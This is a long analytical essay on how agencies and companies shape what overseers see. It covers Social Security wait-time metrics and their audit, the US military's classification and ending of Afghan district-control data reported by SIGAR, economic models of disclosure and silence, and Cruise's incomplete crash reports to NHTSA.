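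The comparisons became more generous the following year. *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (The Daily Upside, 2026) reports that Bisignano told Congress in June 2026 that the average wait in May had been under five minutes, down 89% from an all-time high of 42 minutes. The article dates that high to a year earlier, but it occurred in November 2023, according to the inspector general's figures. From May 2025, when Bisignano arrived, the wait fell by about 60%. That is a good result, which makes the choice of an earlier peak harder to understand.

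Federal News Network's *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) describes a letter to lawmakers, also from June 2026, in which he claimed a 75% cut in phone waits "under his leadership". A 75% cut from the May 2025 average would leave a wait of about three minutes, shorter than the 89% figure implies, so he must have used a different starting point or measure.

SSA's figures for disability claims also depend on the starting point. In June and August 2026 the agency compared the number of people awaiting a first decision with a 2024 peak of nearly 1.3 million, and claimed a cut of more than 30%. In October it switched to the total at the end of fiscal year 2024, nearly 1.2 million, and reported a fall of 23%, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). The agency did not explain the switch, which made the fall look smaller. But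 both comparisons obscured the backlog's recent growth of about 58,000 since the June update, which left it about 26,000 higher than in September 2025.

Another headline figure was that SSA "served" 68 million callers in fiscal year 2025, 65% more than the year before. That count includes callers who dealt only with the automated system, which handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. Subtracting those calls leaves roughly 37.5 million callers whom employees served in 2024 and 33.1 million in 2025. By this estimate, employees served about 4 million fewer callers, and automation accounts for the whole increase.

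The size of the drop is uncertain because the 2024 data came from a different telephone system and the auditors did not verify them. Automation is also not a bad thing for someone who only needs a replacement Medicare card. But SSA does not offer its post-call survey to people who used only the automated system, so the 87% of respondents who said SSA had resolved their issue on the first contact had all spoken to an employee.

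The year's one plain redefinition of a measure also involved automation, and it was honest. SSA had been counting each response in the automated menu as a call, so a caller who asked about a new card and then about an office's address counted twice. In April 2025 it began counting each call once, under the same name. The new figures were more accurate, but the change broke the series, so the auditors could give the average time callers spent in the automated system only from May onwards.

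### Is it correct, and is it the right number?

An auditor can check whether a published figure is correct by repeating the calculation from the original records. But a correct figure can still mislead readers if it does not measure what they think it measures, or if the organisation has other figures that would change their minds.

In her letter to the inspector general, Warren asked whether SSA had given the public "accurate and complete" information on waits, but the office's own objectives left out completeness. The auditors wrote in their methods that they also tested for completeness, and that they looked into why SSA had removed measures and whether it still tracked them. Yet the headline finding covers only accuracy. On the reasons for the removals, the report includes the staff's remark about changing leadership but omits the reason Bisignano had publicly given Congress six months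 earlier.

The auditors' finding that SSA's figures "were accurate" also needed some qualification. According to their appendix, SSA miscounted the callers who gave up on the automated menu from December 2024 to April 2025, and understated the average callback wait by up to a minute from April to June. SSA had corrected both errors, and they matter less than the choice of measure.

Still, the audit gave readers who went past the summary the monthly hold and callback waits that the agency had stopped publishing. The summary itself explains that callbacks count as zero and that this "reduces the average". The auditors also noted that SSA had no median wait, which a few very long or very short waits would affect less than an average. They found that SSA did not record the estimated waits it gave callers either, so nobody could check whether callbacks arrived when people expected them.

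The public argument included very little of this. Bisignano told Fox News that Warren "was completely wrong in everything that she was saying", and Warren replied that he had "lied". The audit supports neither claim. Its data showed, as Warren had complained, that the published average hid much longer waits. But SSA had calculated that average correctly by its own definition, and the auditors made no finding about anyone's intentions.

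Other inspectors general do ask whether a measure is the right one. In August 2025 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported on very similar telephone figures. The IRS had claimed that it answered 88% of calls in the 2024 filing season, with waits averaging three minutes. Those figures covered only 33 of its telephone lines, which handled about two-thirds of the calls it answered, according to WICPA's *IRS should be more transparent with phone service metrics* (2025), a summary from an accountants' institute. The inspector general concluded that the IRS should include more lines and the whole year, and noted that the average speed of answer does not measure the total time a caller spends.

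As the summary describes them, the IRS figures were narrow but not false, and the auditors treated the narrowness as the problem. An inspector general can therefore fault an agency for reporting too narrow a figure, even if the figure is accurate.

This finding is harder to defend because the auditor needs a standard for judging the agency's choice of measure, and the agency can always reply that it prefers another measure. In the Social Security case, the auditors had a standard available. According to SSA's strategic plan, the purpose of reducing the average speed of answer was to give customers a better experience, and the auditors could have asked whether a measure that ignores most of the waiting serves that purpose. They had also listed "Communicate externally" among the internal control principles relevant to the audit.

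### The measure that disappeared from the draft

On 19 March 2026 the Washington Post reported that an unpublished draft of the audit had included "total wait time", the full time a caller took to reach an employee. According to the draft, it averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. Common Dreams, quoting the Post, reported that the passage disappeared after SSA had reviewed the draft. According to The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things*, the Post found the deletion in the file's version history.

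The deleted figures look plausible. About 72% of the callers who reached an employee over the year did so through a callback. If that share held in every month, the method used above gives about 52 minutes for September and 139 minutes for January, close to the range in the draft. The published audit kept the averages for holding and for callbacks, so readers could still work out the deleted figures, but it omitted the one figure that a journalist could have compared directly with SSA's seven minutes.

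Nobody has publicly established why the passage was removed. A version history can show that text disappeared between drafts, but not what officials told the auditors. SSA might have argued at the comment stage that adding time on hold to time spent waiting for a callback mixes two different things, and the auditors could have accepted that in good faith. They could also have given in to officials who were embarrassed by the number.

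The New Republic's headline blames the administration outright, which goes further than the article's evidence, because the inspector general's office issues the report and is responsible for its contents. Neither The New Republic nor Common Dreams carries an explanation from SSA or the inspector general's office. *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage* (2026), the advocacy group Social Security Works' response the same day, treated the matter as settled. A short note in the published audit, saying that the auditors had considered a combined measure and why they had left it out, would have made these suspicions much easier to judge.

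The agency did not restore the withdrawn measures after the audit. CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a think-tank analysis with data up to February 2026, still describes the figures on hold and callback waits as pared back. According to Foster (2026), in *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*, the inspector general's office repeated in its annual review of the agency's main challenges, issued on 6 November 2026, that counting callers who accept a callback as not waiting lowers the reported average.

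## What happened when agencies stopped publishing key measures?

After the Social Security Administration took its waiting times off the web, auditors could still work them out because the agency had kept its telephone records. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) could not always do the same with the US military's figures on the Afghan war. Between September 2017 and March 2019, the military command in Afghanistan classified some figures, barred SIGAR from publishing others, and finally stopped producing the best-known one. The public lost access to figures in all three cases, but SIGAR's own position was very different in each.

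Every quarter, SIGAR sent US agencies in Afghanistan a list of questions, known as a data call, and used the answers in a report to Congress. The military's answers came through the Defense Department from the headquarters of US Forces-Afghanistan and of Resolute Support, the NATO mission that trained and advised Afghan forces. General John Nicholson, an American, commanded both. According to SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2018), officers at the two headquarters decided whether to classify or restrict an answer, and the Defense Department had to respect any NATO marking when it passed the answer on. The commands therefore decided who could see figures that measured their own progress, and SIGAR could question a marking but had to obey it.

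### The figures the command classified in 2017

The command had already classified many kinds of data on the Afghan forces in January 2015, but reversed itself a few weeks later. *Govt Backtracks on Classifying Afghanistan Data*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the command's defence of the original decision. The command argued that the United States classifies readiness reports on its own forces, so a reliable partner should do the same for the Afghans. It added that President Ashraf Ghani wanted the readiness data to stay classified.

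The restrictions of 2017 lasted longer. Some of the answers SIGAR received on 21 September were already classified, and on 15 October the command classified many others that it had sent as unclassified. SIGAR (2017) lists the restricted information in a table dated 31 October, with 33 entries in six categories.

| Information on Afghan forces | New marking | Public since about |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | NATO Restricted | 2009, with a gap from 2010 to 2014 |
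| Performance assessments | NATO Secret | 2009 for the army and police, 2012 for the ministries |
| Monthly attrition (the rate at which soldiers and police left) | NATO Secret | 2013 |
| Equipment readiness by army corps and police zone | NATO Secret | 2016 for the army, 2017 for the police |
| Actual strength as a percentage of the goal | Mostly NATO Confidential | 2012 for the whole force |
| Exact numbers of personnel | Mostly NATO Confidential | 2009 for the whole force |

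Of the 33 entries, 26 had arrived unclassified. SIGAR later explained that the command had already sent the data unmarked over an unclassified network, so the late classification left secret material on ordinary computers at several agencies.

The rule on troop numbers was particularly odd. SIGAR could publish the Afghan army's approximate size and its target size, but not side by side. It therefore couldn't tell readers whether the army was at 90% of its goal or 70%. The rule can't have kept much from an enemy who read public reports, since the Defense Department printed the exact goal in one that December.

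Navy Captain Tom Gresback, a spokesman for the command, told NPR that the Afghan government had requested the classification for operational security. He said Afghanistan was a sovereign country and had decided that the information might help the enemy. That is a serious reason, particularly for data on the readiness of each corps's equipment, which could show the Taliban where to attack. But SIGAR's table lists an Afghan decision as the justification for only one entry, casualties. For the other 32, it lists a "new interpretation" of Resolute Support's own classification guide. The command also told SIGAR that the same standard did not apply to the Afghan air force, so the readiness of its aircraft stayed unclassified.

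The two explanations are compatible, because the command may have reread its guide at the Afghans' request. But the reason fits some entries much better than others. The Taliban would probably have learned little from a three-month-old national percentage, a measure that had been public since 2012.

SIGAR noticed the change because it had asked the same questions as before. It reported the change prominently in its October report, which the Washington Examiner covered the same day in *US military classifies Afghanistan data as Taliban make gains* (2017). According to *Pentagon Nixes Release of Afghan Reconstruction Data Again*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, posted SIGAR's memorandum and table online the following Monday, so the public could at least see which measures were no longer published.

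The Lead Inspector General (2017), whose reports on overseas military operations combine the work of several IGs, disclosed that attrition, casualty, readiness and personnel figures from its earlier reports were now classified, along with ratings of the Afghan government's capabilities. It left them out of its public version. Like SIGAR, it told readers that it was withholding the information but could not overrule the classification.

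### An order not to publish, and its reversal

The October restrictions had still allowed SIGAR to publish figures on control of Afghanistan's districts. Since January 2016 it had reported how many of the 407 districts the government controlled or influenced, how many the insurgents did, and how many the two sides contested. It later added estimates of the population and land in each category. In its response for the January 2018 report, the command marked the figures as unclassified but not releasable to the public. John Sopko, the special inspector general, told Congress that his office had never before been ordered to withhold unclassified information from taxpayers.

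The subject stayed in public view despite the order. Nicholson had discussed population figures with reporters on 28 November, and the Defense Department had published them in a report in December. SIGAR printed those older figures in its public report and put the newer ones in a classified annex. Members of Congress with the right clearance could read the annex, but many of their staff could not.

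Within a day of the report's release, the command blamed a labelling mistake. RFE/RL's *'Human Error' Blamed For Reclassification Of Afghan War Data* (2018) quotes Gresback as saying that Resolute Support had not intended to withhold information included in earlier reports. The command attributed the mistake to confusion between the NATO and U.S. systems for unclassified material.

This explanation is plausible. SIGAR's table from the previous October distinguishes "NATO Unclassified" from a separate NATO marking for information that the public may see, so an officer could easily have picked the wrong one. But the command had several chances to catch the error. Long War Journal's *Resolute Support claims human error led to withholding district control data* (2018) reproduces the note marking the answer "not releasable to the public". Another answer, on the readiness of Mi-17 helicopters,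 had a similar marking. SIGAR's spokeswoman, Jennifer George-Nichol, said that before publishing, the office had asked the Defense Department and Resolute Support to clarify the marking, according to Inside Defense's *SIGAR hasn't received formal clearance to release Taliban district-control data*. Neither explained the decision. If the marking was a mistake, nobody corrected it until journalists asked, a complaint that Sopko also made.

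Despite the public statement, SIGAR still had no formal permission to publish when BuzzFeed News asked that afternoon (*How To Deal With Bad News From Afghanistan*). SIGAR received permission on 15 February. The command told SIGAR that the instruction had been an error, and it declassified a detailed map and its rating for each district. SIGAR published all of this in an addendum dated 26 February, according to FAS (2018). The addendum gave readers more detail than the January report normally would have.

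### What the addendum contained

The figures in SIGAR (2018), the addendum, describe October 2017:

| | Government control or influence | Contested | Insurgent control or influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | 227 (55.8%) | 122 (30%) | 58 (14.3%) |
| Population | 20.9 million (64%) | 7.8 million (24%) | 3.9 million (12%) |
| Land | 58.9% | 20.8% | 20.2% |

The government's share of districts was the lowest since SIGAR began analysing the data in December 2015, and the insurgents' share was the highest, having doubled in that time. The land figures were more mixed, as both sides had gained 0.3 percentage points since the previous quarter at the expense of contested areas.

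The full breakdown made it possible to check earlier claims about the war. In his November briefing, Nicholson had said that control of the population was roughly the same as in 2016, which was accurate for the government's share. SIGAR pointed out that he had not mentioned the insurgents' share, which had risen by four percentage points over the year while the contested share fell by five. The command's partial release on 30 January had led BuzzFeed News to report that insurgents controlled or influenced 44% of the country. The addendum supports that figure only for districts, and only if every contested district is counted as an insurgent one.

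The ratings were rough. Resolute Support considered governance, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications in each district, and gave the district a level from 1 (insurgent control) to 5 (government control). Commanders made a subjective judgement about these factors as a whole, using what they knew of local conditions. In May 2017 Resolute Support had told SIGAR that it was improving the method by making it more subjective, with ratings based on regional commanders' informed opinions. Some of the movement in the figures since 2015 may therefore come from this change in method, although the addendum's trends do not separate out its effect.

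In 2018, SIGAR also had to issue an addendum when the Defense Department revised the Afghan force-strength figures it had supplied, according to Inside Defense's *DOD corrects Afghan end-strength figures reported to SIGAR*. Sopko wrote that his office had usually received timely and accurate information since 2008, but that for three quarters the military had classified and restricted data "in a seemingly haphazard fashion". The October 2017 restrictions and the January 2018 order also look more like disorder than a plan to hide bad news, since the Defense Department kept publishing some of the same figures itself.

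### The end of the district ratings

In March 2019 Resolute Support formally notified SIGAR that it had stopped rating the districts, and SIGAR reported the decision on 30 April. The last ratings were for 22 October 2018, when the government controlled or influenced 54% of districts, down from 72% in November 2015, according to KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have A Key Data Point*, an NPR report. About 63% of the population lived under government control or influence.

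SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019) gives the military's reasons. In January the Defense Department told SIGAR that the ratings did not indicate whether the American strategy was working, particularly now that an envoy, Zalmay Khalilzad, was negotiating with the Taliban. It added that the models that produced the data were uncertain and that the underlying assessments were partly subjective. It wanted to focus instead on ending the war on favourable terms. Resolute Support wrote that the ratings were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander, General Austin Miller. No other product or forum within the command reported who controlled each district.

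These reasons have some merit. A commander who no longer aims to capture territory has less use for a count of it, and regional officers could spend their time on other work. Long War Journal (2019) notes that Miller was relying on the State Department's diplomacy to reach a political settlement, but also accuses the military of moving the goalposts.

The military's earlier statements make its reasons harder to accept. In November 2017, Nicholson called it a strategic priority to bring 80% of the population under government control by the end of 2019. With fourteen months left, the last published figure was about 17 points short. The Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent* also notes that senior officers had presented the data as an important measure of success. The objection that the data were subjective was especially weak, because Resolute Support had made the ratings more subjective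 in 2017 and described the change as an improvement.

The command was also still using the data to support the case for negotiation in late January 2019. It told SIGAR then that a political settlement required both sides to believe they were in a stalemate, and that the small variation in the district figures supported the view that the war was a stalemate. About two months later the command ended the ratings, so nobody could use them to check whether the stalemate was continuing.

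SIGAR replied that it had itself reported the ratings' limitations, including their growing subjectivity, and agreed that the ratings alone could not show whether the strategy was succeeding. But it argued that they were the only unclassified measure from the command that consistently tracked changes in security on the ground. Heather Robinson, who wrote the security chapters of SIGAR's quarterly reports, said on its podcast, *Operation Oversight* (2019), that in her experience the military usually ended a measure when it had a newer or better one for the same trend. This was among the first cases she knew of in which it had stopped producing an important measure without replacing it.

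### Why SIGAR had nothing left to ask for

The 2019 report lists "discontinued" data separately from data that the military had classified or restricted. The difference determined what an inspector could do.

| What the command did | Did the figures still exist? | What SIGAR could do | What could restore them to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified Afghan force data, 2017 | Yes | Read them and report them in a classified annex | A decision to declassify |
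| Forbade release of unclassified district figures, 2018 | Yes | Read them and report them in a classified annex | A new marking, which came 16 days after the report |
| Stopped rating districts, 2019 | No, after October 2018 | Report that they had ended | Nothing, for the months without ratings |

In October 2017 the command classified the exact size of the Afghan army and police and how close it was to the goal, but by April 2019 SIGAR was again publishing both (306,807, or 87.2% of the goal). SIGAR's chart of the force's size had a number for every year since 2015, so the classification left no permanent gap in it. The numbers came from the Afghan authorities, and the command warned that it could not validate them. Casualty totals and several other measures remained classified, but SIGAR still received them.

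An inspector general's right to records covers only records that exist. The command produced no district ratings after October 2018, so SIGAR could not have obtained any, whether by subpoena or with a general's cooperation. The special inspector general for the bank rescue had filled a similar gap by surveying the banks, but SIGAR could hardly do the same. The ratings had depended on regional commanders' knowledge of 407 districts in the middle of a war, and the command had stopped asking for their judgement.

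SIGAR used the other measures it had and explained the weaknesses of each. Resolute Support counted 22,669 attacks by insurgents in 2018. From November 2018 to January 2019, the monthly average was 19% higher than in the preceding period. SIGAR also asked for the first time how many attacks had caused casualties, and the total for 2018 was 10,990. A separate project that collects media reports of violence recorded 39% more incidents over the winter than a year earlier.

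These figures measure how much fighting there was, not who held the ground. A district the Taliban held securely might have had very few attacks. The official count also excluded attacks by American and Afghan forces, and the Defense Department had warned that Afghan units did not always report attacks that caused no casualties.

Civilian casualties were easier to check than the district ratings because the United Nations kept its own count. For air strikes by American, allied and Afghan forces in 2018, SIGAR printed both the UN's figure of 1,015 civilians killed or injured and Resolute Support's figure of 183. If Resolute Support had dropped its count, readers would still have had the UN's, but SIGAR had no comparable second source for the district ratings.

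### Who felt the loss

The end of the ratings is difficult to connect to any particular decision. The command said that Miller did not need them, and American negotiators were already meeting the Taliban when the ratings stopped. The ratings had not obviously driven troop numbers before then, either. The United States reported about 14,000 military personnel in Afghanistan from November 2017 to March 2019, while the government's share of districts slipped.

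The Afghan government fell to the Taliban in August 2021, almost three years after the last rating. More ratings might have given some warning. But they might also have kept showing little movement, as they had from May 2017 to October 2018, or regional commanders might have misjudged their districts.

The loss is clearer for people outside the command. Congressional staff without clearances, journalists and voters had used the district figures as one of the few regular indications of how the war was going, and they could not read the classified annex. After March 2019, even members of Congress with full clearances had no newer ratings to read there.

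SIGAR detected all three changes because it asked the military a fixed list of questions every quarter. It told Congress each time and printed the military's explanations alongside its own objections. Press attention seems to have helped in January 2018, when the command only had to change a marking. In 2019 the command's decision to stop the ratings led to what VOA called an increasingly tense showdown between the military and its watchdog, but the command did not resume them. SIGAR closed on 31 January 2026, ending its quarterly questions.

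## Does silence give bad results away?

When the military stopped rating Afghan districts, readers had to guess what the missing figures would have shown, and a suspicious reader might have guessed that they were bad. Two economists argued in 1981 that this suspicion can be powerful enough to make disclosure laws unnecessary. If readers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent, every organisation whose result is better than the worst gains by publishing it. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, an inspector would only have to check that published figures were true, because readers' suspicion would lead organisations to publish their results.

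### Why everyone but the worst would publish

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three", but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so. In the same way, a buyer can conclude that "at least six" means exactly six.

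The argument also applies to test scores. Suppose many firms have each tested a product, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay more for a higher score. Each firm can publish its true score or keep quiet. Customers can't tell the silent firms apart, so they value each silent firm's product at the average score of that group.

| Step | Scores of the firms still silent | What customers think a silent firm scored | Who now gains by publishing |
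|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Firms above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | Firms above 25 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Firms above 12.5 |
| 7 | 0 to 1.6 | 0.8 | Firms above 0.8 |

At step 1, a firm that scored 49 stays silent because customers assume it scored 50. Once the better firms have published, customers assume it scored 25, so it gains by publishing its 49. This continues until only a firm that scored zero has nothing to gain by publishing. The steps don't have to take any time, since customers and firms who can follow the reasoning would go straight to the end.

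Grossman supposes that a good seller and a bad one make the same vague statement. Buyers will then offer a price between what the two products are worth, so the good seller could get more by stating the exact quality. The two would therefore never make the same statement. Grossman chose a hard case, with one seller, no competitors and customers who would never return, and even there a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

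Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party tries to influence a decision by choosing which data to show. His examples include a regulated firm dealing with its regulator and a salesman dealing with a customer. The decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" about anything missing, so the interested party can do no better than to disclose everything.

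### What has to be true for this to work

| Premise | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Nobody publishes a false figure | A bad performer can claim a good score |
| Publishing and checking a figure cost almost nothing | Poor performers save the cost and stay silent |
| Readers agree on which results are better | A firm can't tell which results to show |
| Readers know that the organisation has a result | A bad result can pass for no result |
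| Readers work out why an organisation would stay silent | Silence gets the benefit of the doubt |
| Readers can act on what they conclude | Their suspicion costs the organisation nothing |

If publishing costs a firm the equivalent of five points on the scale, only firms that scored below 10 stay silent. A firm that scored 10 and publishes ends up with 5 after the cost, which is also the average score of the silent firms. Grossman suggested that sellers could offer a warranty when describing quality would cost too much, and that buyers would distrust anyone who offered less than full cover. Public agencies can rarely offer anything similar.

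The last premise is doubtful for government figures. A customer who distrusts a seller can decline to buy, but someone claiming a Social Security benefit can't take the claim to another agency. Any pressure has to come from Congress or the press, and it may be weak or slow.

For silence to give bad results away, readers also have to pay attention. In Milgrom's game, one possible outcome is that the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman never says anything useful. Milgrom set this outcome aside because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information. That assumption is reasonable for someone about to spend money, but perhaps less so for a legislator with hundreds of reports to read.

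### When readers cannot tell whether a result exists

Milgrom noted that much depends on readers knowing that a result exists. In his basic model the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that a better model might make the amount of data uncertain, but he did not develop one.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked the related question of why company managers often hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so they can't treat silence as proof of a bad one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simpler example, of a seller whose information about a product is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good news and keeps quiet about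 bad news, and buyers can't tell whether silence means bad news or an inconclusive finding.

The test scores show how much this doubt can hide. Scale them from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the share of firms that never ran the test. Assume that customers know *p* but not which firms it covers. Tested firms with scores below some threshold *t* stay silent. The silent firms therefore fall into two groups:

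- untested firms, a share *p* of all firms, whose products would have scored 1/2 on average;
- tested firms that are hiding a bad score, a share (1 − *p*)*t* of all firms, whose average score is *t*/2.

Customers value a silent firm at the average across both groups. A firm that scored exactly *t* must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average has to equal *t*:

*t* = [*p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*)*t* × *t*/2] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*]

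Multiplying out gives (1 − *p*)*t*² + 2*pt* − *p* = 0. The positive solution is *t* = √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*).

| Firms that never ran the test | Scores that stay hidden, out of 100 | Share of silent firms that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 20% | Below 31 | 55% |
| 5% | Below 18 | 78% |
| 1% | Below 9 | 90% |

Even if only one firm in a hundred has no result, a firm that scored 8 can stay silent and pass for untested. Customers in this example are as rational as Grossman's and discount silent firms by the right amount on average, but they can't tell which of those firms are hiding a score. When a fifth of firms have not run the test, a customer who accused a silent firm of hiding a score would be wrong nearly half the time.

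This suggests a fairly modest rule: organisations must declare which tests they have run, even if they may keep the results private. Readers could then distinguish untested firms from those withholding a score, and could take the second group's silence as a sign of a bad result, as buyers do with Grossman's apple sellers. The rule would also be manageable for an inspector, because checking a list of tests against an organisation's records is easier than judging whether it chose a fair measure, although someone must still have the right to see the records.

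The declaration must state how many times the organisation ran each test. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer can do this only if they know the salesman has more data. Suppose each run's score is pure chance, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Three runs will average 50, but the best three out of ten will average about 82.

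### Are readers suspicious enough?

Readers' doubt about whether a result exists can't explain every silence. Social Security removed its callback wait times in June 2025, only weeks after readers had seen them. The agency still gained enough from silence, or lost little enough, to leave them off.

One possible reason is that readers are too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with laboratory experiments in which one player, the sender, had private information and decided whether to reveal it to another, the receiver. Senders also stated how they believed receivers would act, and receivers stated what they believed about the information that senders had held back. The experimenters could therefore distinguish players who misjudged the situation from those who judged it correctly but acted oddly.

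Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted largely in line with their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about withheld information, so senders had good reason to withhold it.

Even a minority of trusting readers can matter. Return to the case where every firm has run the test, but suppose that some customers assume a silent firm has an average score of 50, while the rest reason as Grossman expected. If a firm cares about the average opinion of all its customers and a fifth of them are trusting, scores below about 17 stay hidden. If half are trusting, the figure is about 33. (In general it is 100*n* ÷ (1 + *n*), where *n* is the trusting share.)

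Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback". People may well learn to be suspicious if they repeatedly find out what was withheld, but outside a laboratory they seldom find out. The Social Security audit of December 2025 provided some of this feedback by publishing the withheld figures, but it did so only once and six months late. Professional analysts and specialist reporters, however, have more practice than the public at reading incomplete figures, and a simple game is weak evidence of how they would respond.

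### The temptation not to measure

In practice, a firm chooses whether to run the test, though the discussion so far has assumed that this is a matter of luck. A duty to declare tests changes what the firm gains by testing.

If half of firms have not run the test, a tested firm that scores badly can stay silent, and customers will value it at 41. Firms that score well publish, and their scores average 71. Before it knows its result, a firm that tests can therefore expect customers to value it at about 59, compared with 41 if it doesn't test, partly because it can hide a bad result.

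If every firm must declare its tests, the tested firms end up publishing their scores, which average 50. Customers know which firms have not run the test and value them at 50 too, so on average a firm gains nothing by testing. If a regulator also imposes a penalty worth 30 points on any firm that scores below 20, one tested firm in five is penalized, and the expected value of testing falls to 44. A firm that considers only its reputation would then prefer not to test.

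This leaves out the benefit of knowing the results. A firm that tests its product can find a fault and fix it, and many organisations would measure their own work even if nobody else saw the results. But the temptation to stop measuring is strongest where a figure is more useful to outsiders than to managers, as the military command in Afghanistan said of its district ratings. An organisation that has stopped measuring can still comply with a duty to declare its tests, because it has none to declare.

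The incentive to test therefore depends on whether overseers treat a missing test more harshly than a bad result. In the example with the penalty, a firm would go back to testing if customers or regulators valued an untested product at 40 instead of 50. Heavy penalties for bad scores would discourage testing if overseers ignored missing ones. An overseer who wants to know about problems may have to be more lenient with organisations that find and report their own.

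Even an organisation that measures and publishes everything may change its behaviour to suit the measure. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials try to use it for control. In the same decade, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they tempt others to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track.

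If a city fines its bus company for late arrivals, drivers might start skipping stops to keep to the timetable. The punctuality figure would still be accurate, complete and defined as before, but the service would be worse. Neither a duty to declare tests nor suspicion of silence would reveal this, because the company has withheld nothing. An inspector would have to check something the fine does not depend on, such as the number of passengers left waiting at stops.

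Goodhart and Campbell described a tendency, which is stronger when people can easily improve the figure without improving the service. Social Security's decision to move field office staff to the phones may be a mild case, because callers did wait less, whatever happened to waits in the offices.

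## How have regulated technology companies shaped what overseers see?

A company required to report its results can't stay silent, but it still writes the report itself. Companies that make or run self-driving cars have had to file such reports since 2021. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), left the worst fact about a crash out of its first two reports to the federal regulator. Later investigations showed almost hour by hour how that happened.

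### The order to report crashes

The duty to report crashes comes from *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects for the Department of Transportation. NHTSA sent the order to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. FleetOwner quotes NHTSA as saying it wanted to find safety problems quickly in a technology that companies were testing on public roads.

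The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, as in Cruise's taxis, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed while a human driver supervises. A crash can count if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it, so a company can't leave out a crash just because the system switched itself off shortly before the impact.

In 2023 a company had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report on the tenth day. If it later learned anything important, it had to file again by the middle of the following month. The form had a narrative section for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A company could owe a penalty for each day it failed to comply with the reporting order.

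### What Cruise knew and what it told

Most of the detail about Cruise comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing services in the state.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

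The first news stories blamed Cruise and did not mention the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Cruise's executives concentrated on getting journalists a video that proved otherwise, but the version they showed ended before the Cruise car touched the woman. The lawyers found no conclusive evidence that anyone at the company, apart from a contractor at the scene, knew about the dragging that night. But an engineer reported the dragging in the company's emergency chat at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees had heard about it before the first meeting with officials that morning. Cruise still didn't correct what it had told the press.

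Staff planned to play officials a 45-second recording from nine cameras that showed the dragging, and to let the video "speak for itself". They would discuss the dragging if somebody asked.

| Who received it | What Cruise provided | Was the dragging in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, from the night of the crash | A 21-second video and a statement | No |
| NHTSA, morning of 3 October | A video that cut out | No |
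| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), late that morning | A video; the two sides disagree about which | Not in words |
| NHTSA, 1:40 p.m. | The full video | Yes, in the pictures |
| NHTSA, 2:37 p.m. | The one-day report | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, played several times | Yes, and officials asked about it |
| NHTSA, 11 October | The ten-day report | No |
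| CPUC, 19 October | Written answers and the full video | Only in the pictures |
| NHTSA, 3 November | An updated report | Yes, in words |

The meeting with the city officials suggests that the plan could have worked. They saw the same recording over a good connection, noticed that the car had moved again and asked why. But the plan depended on the internet connection and on officials spotting the movement in one of nine small pictures. When the video cut out while NHTSA was watching, nobody from Cruise described the missing part. One of the company's lawyers told a colleague afterwards that the video had stopped before the car started moving again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the complete version.

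The same lawyer received the draft of the one-day report later that morning. The paralegal who wrote it told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging. The reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and removed a line about the car being undamaged, but nobody discussed whether to mention the dragging.

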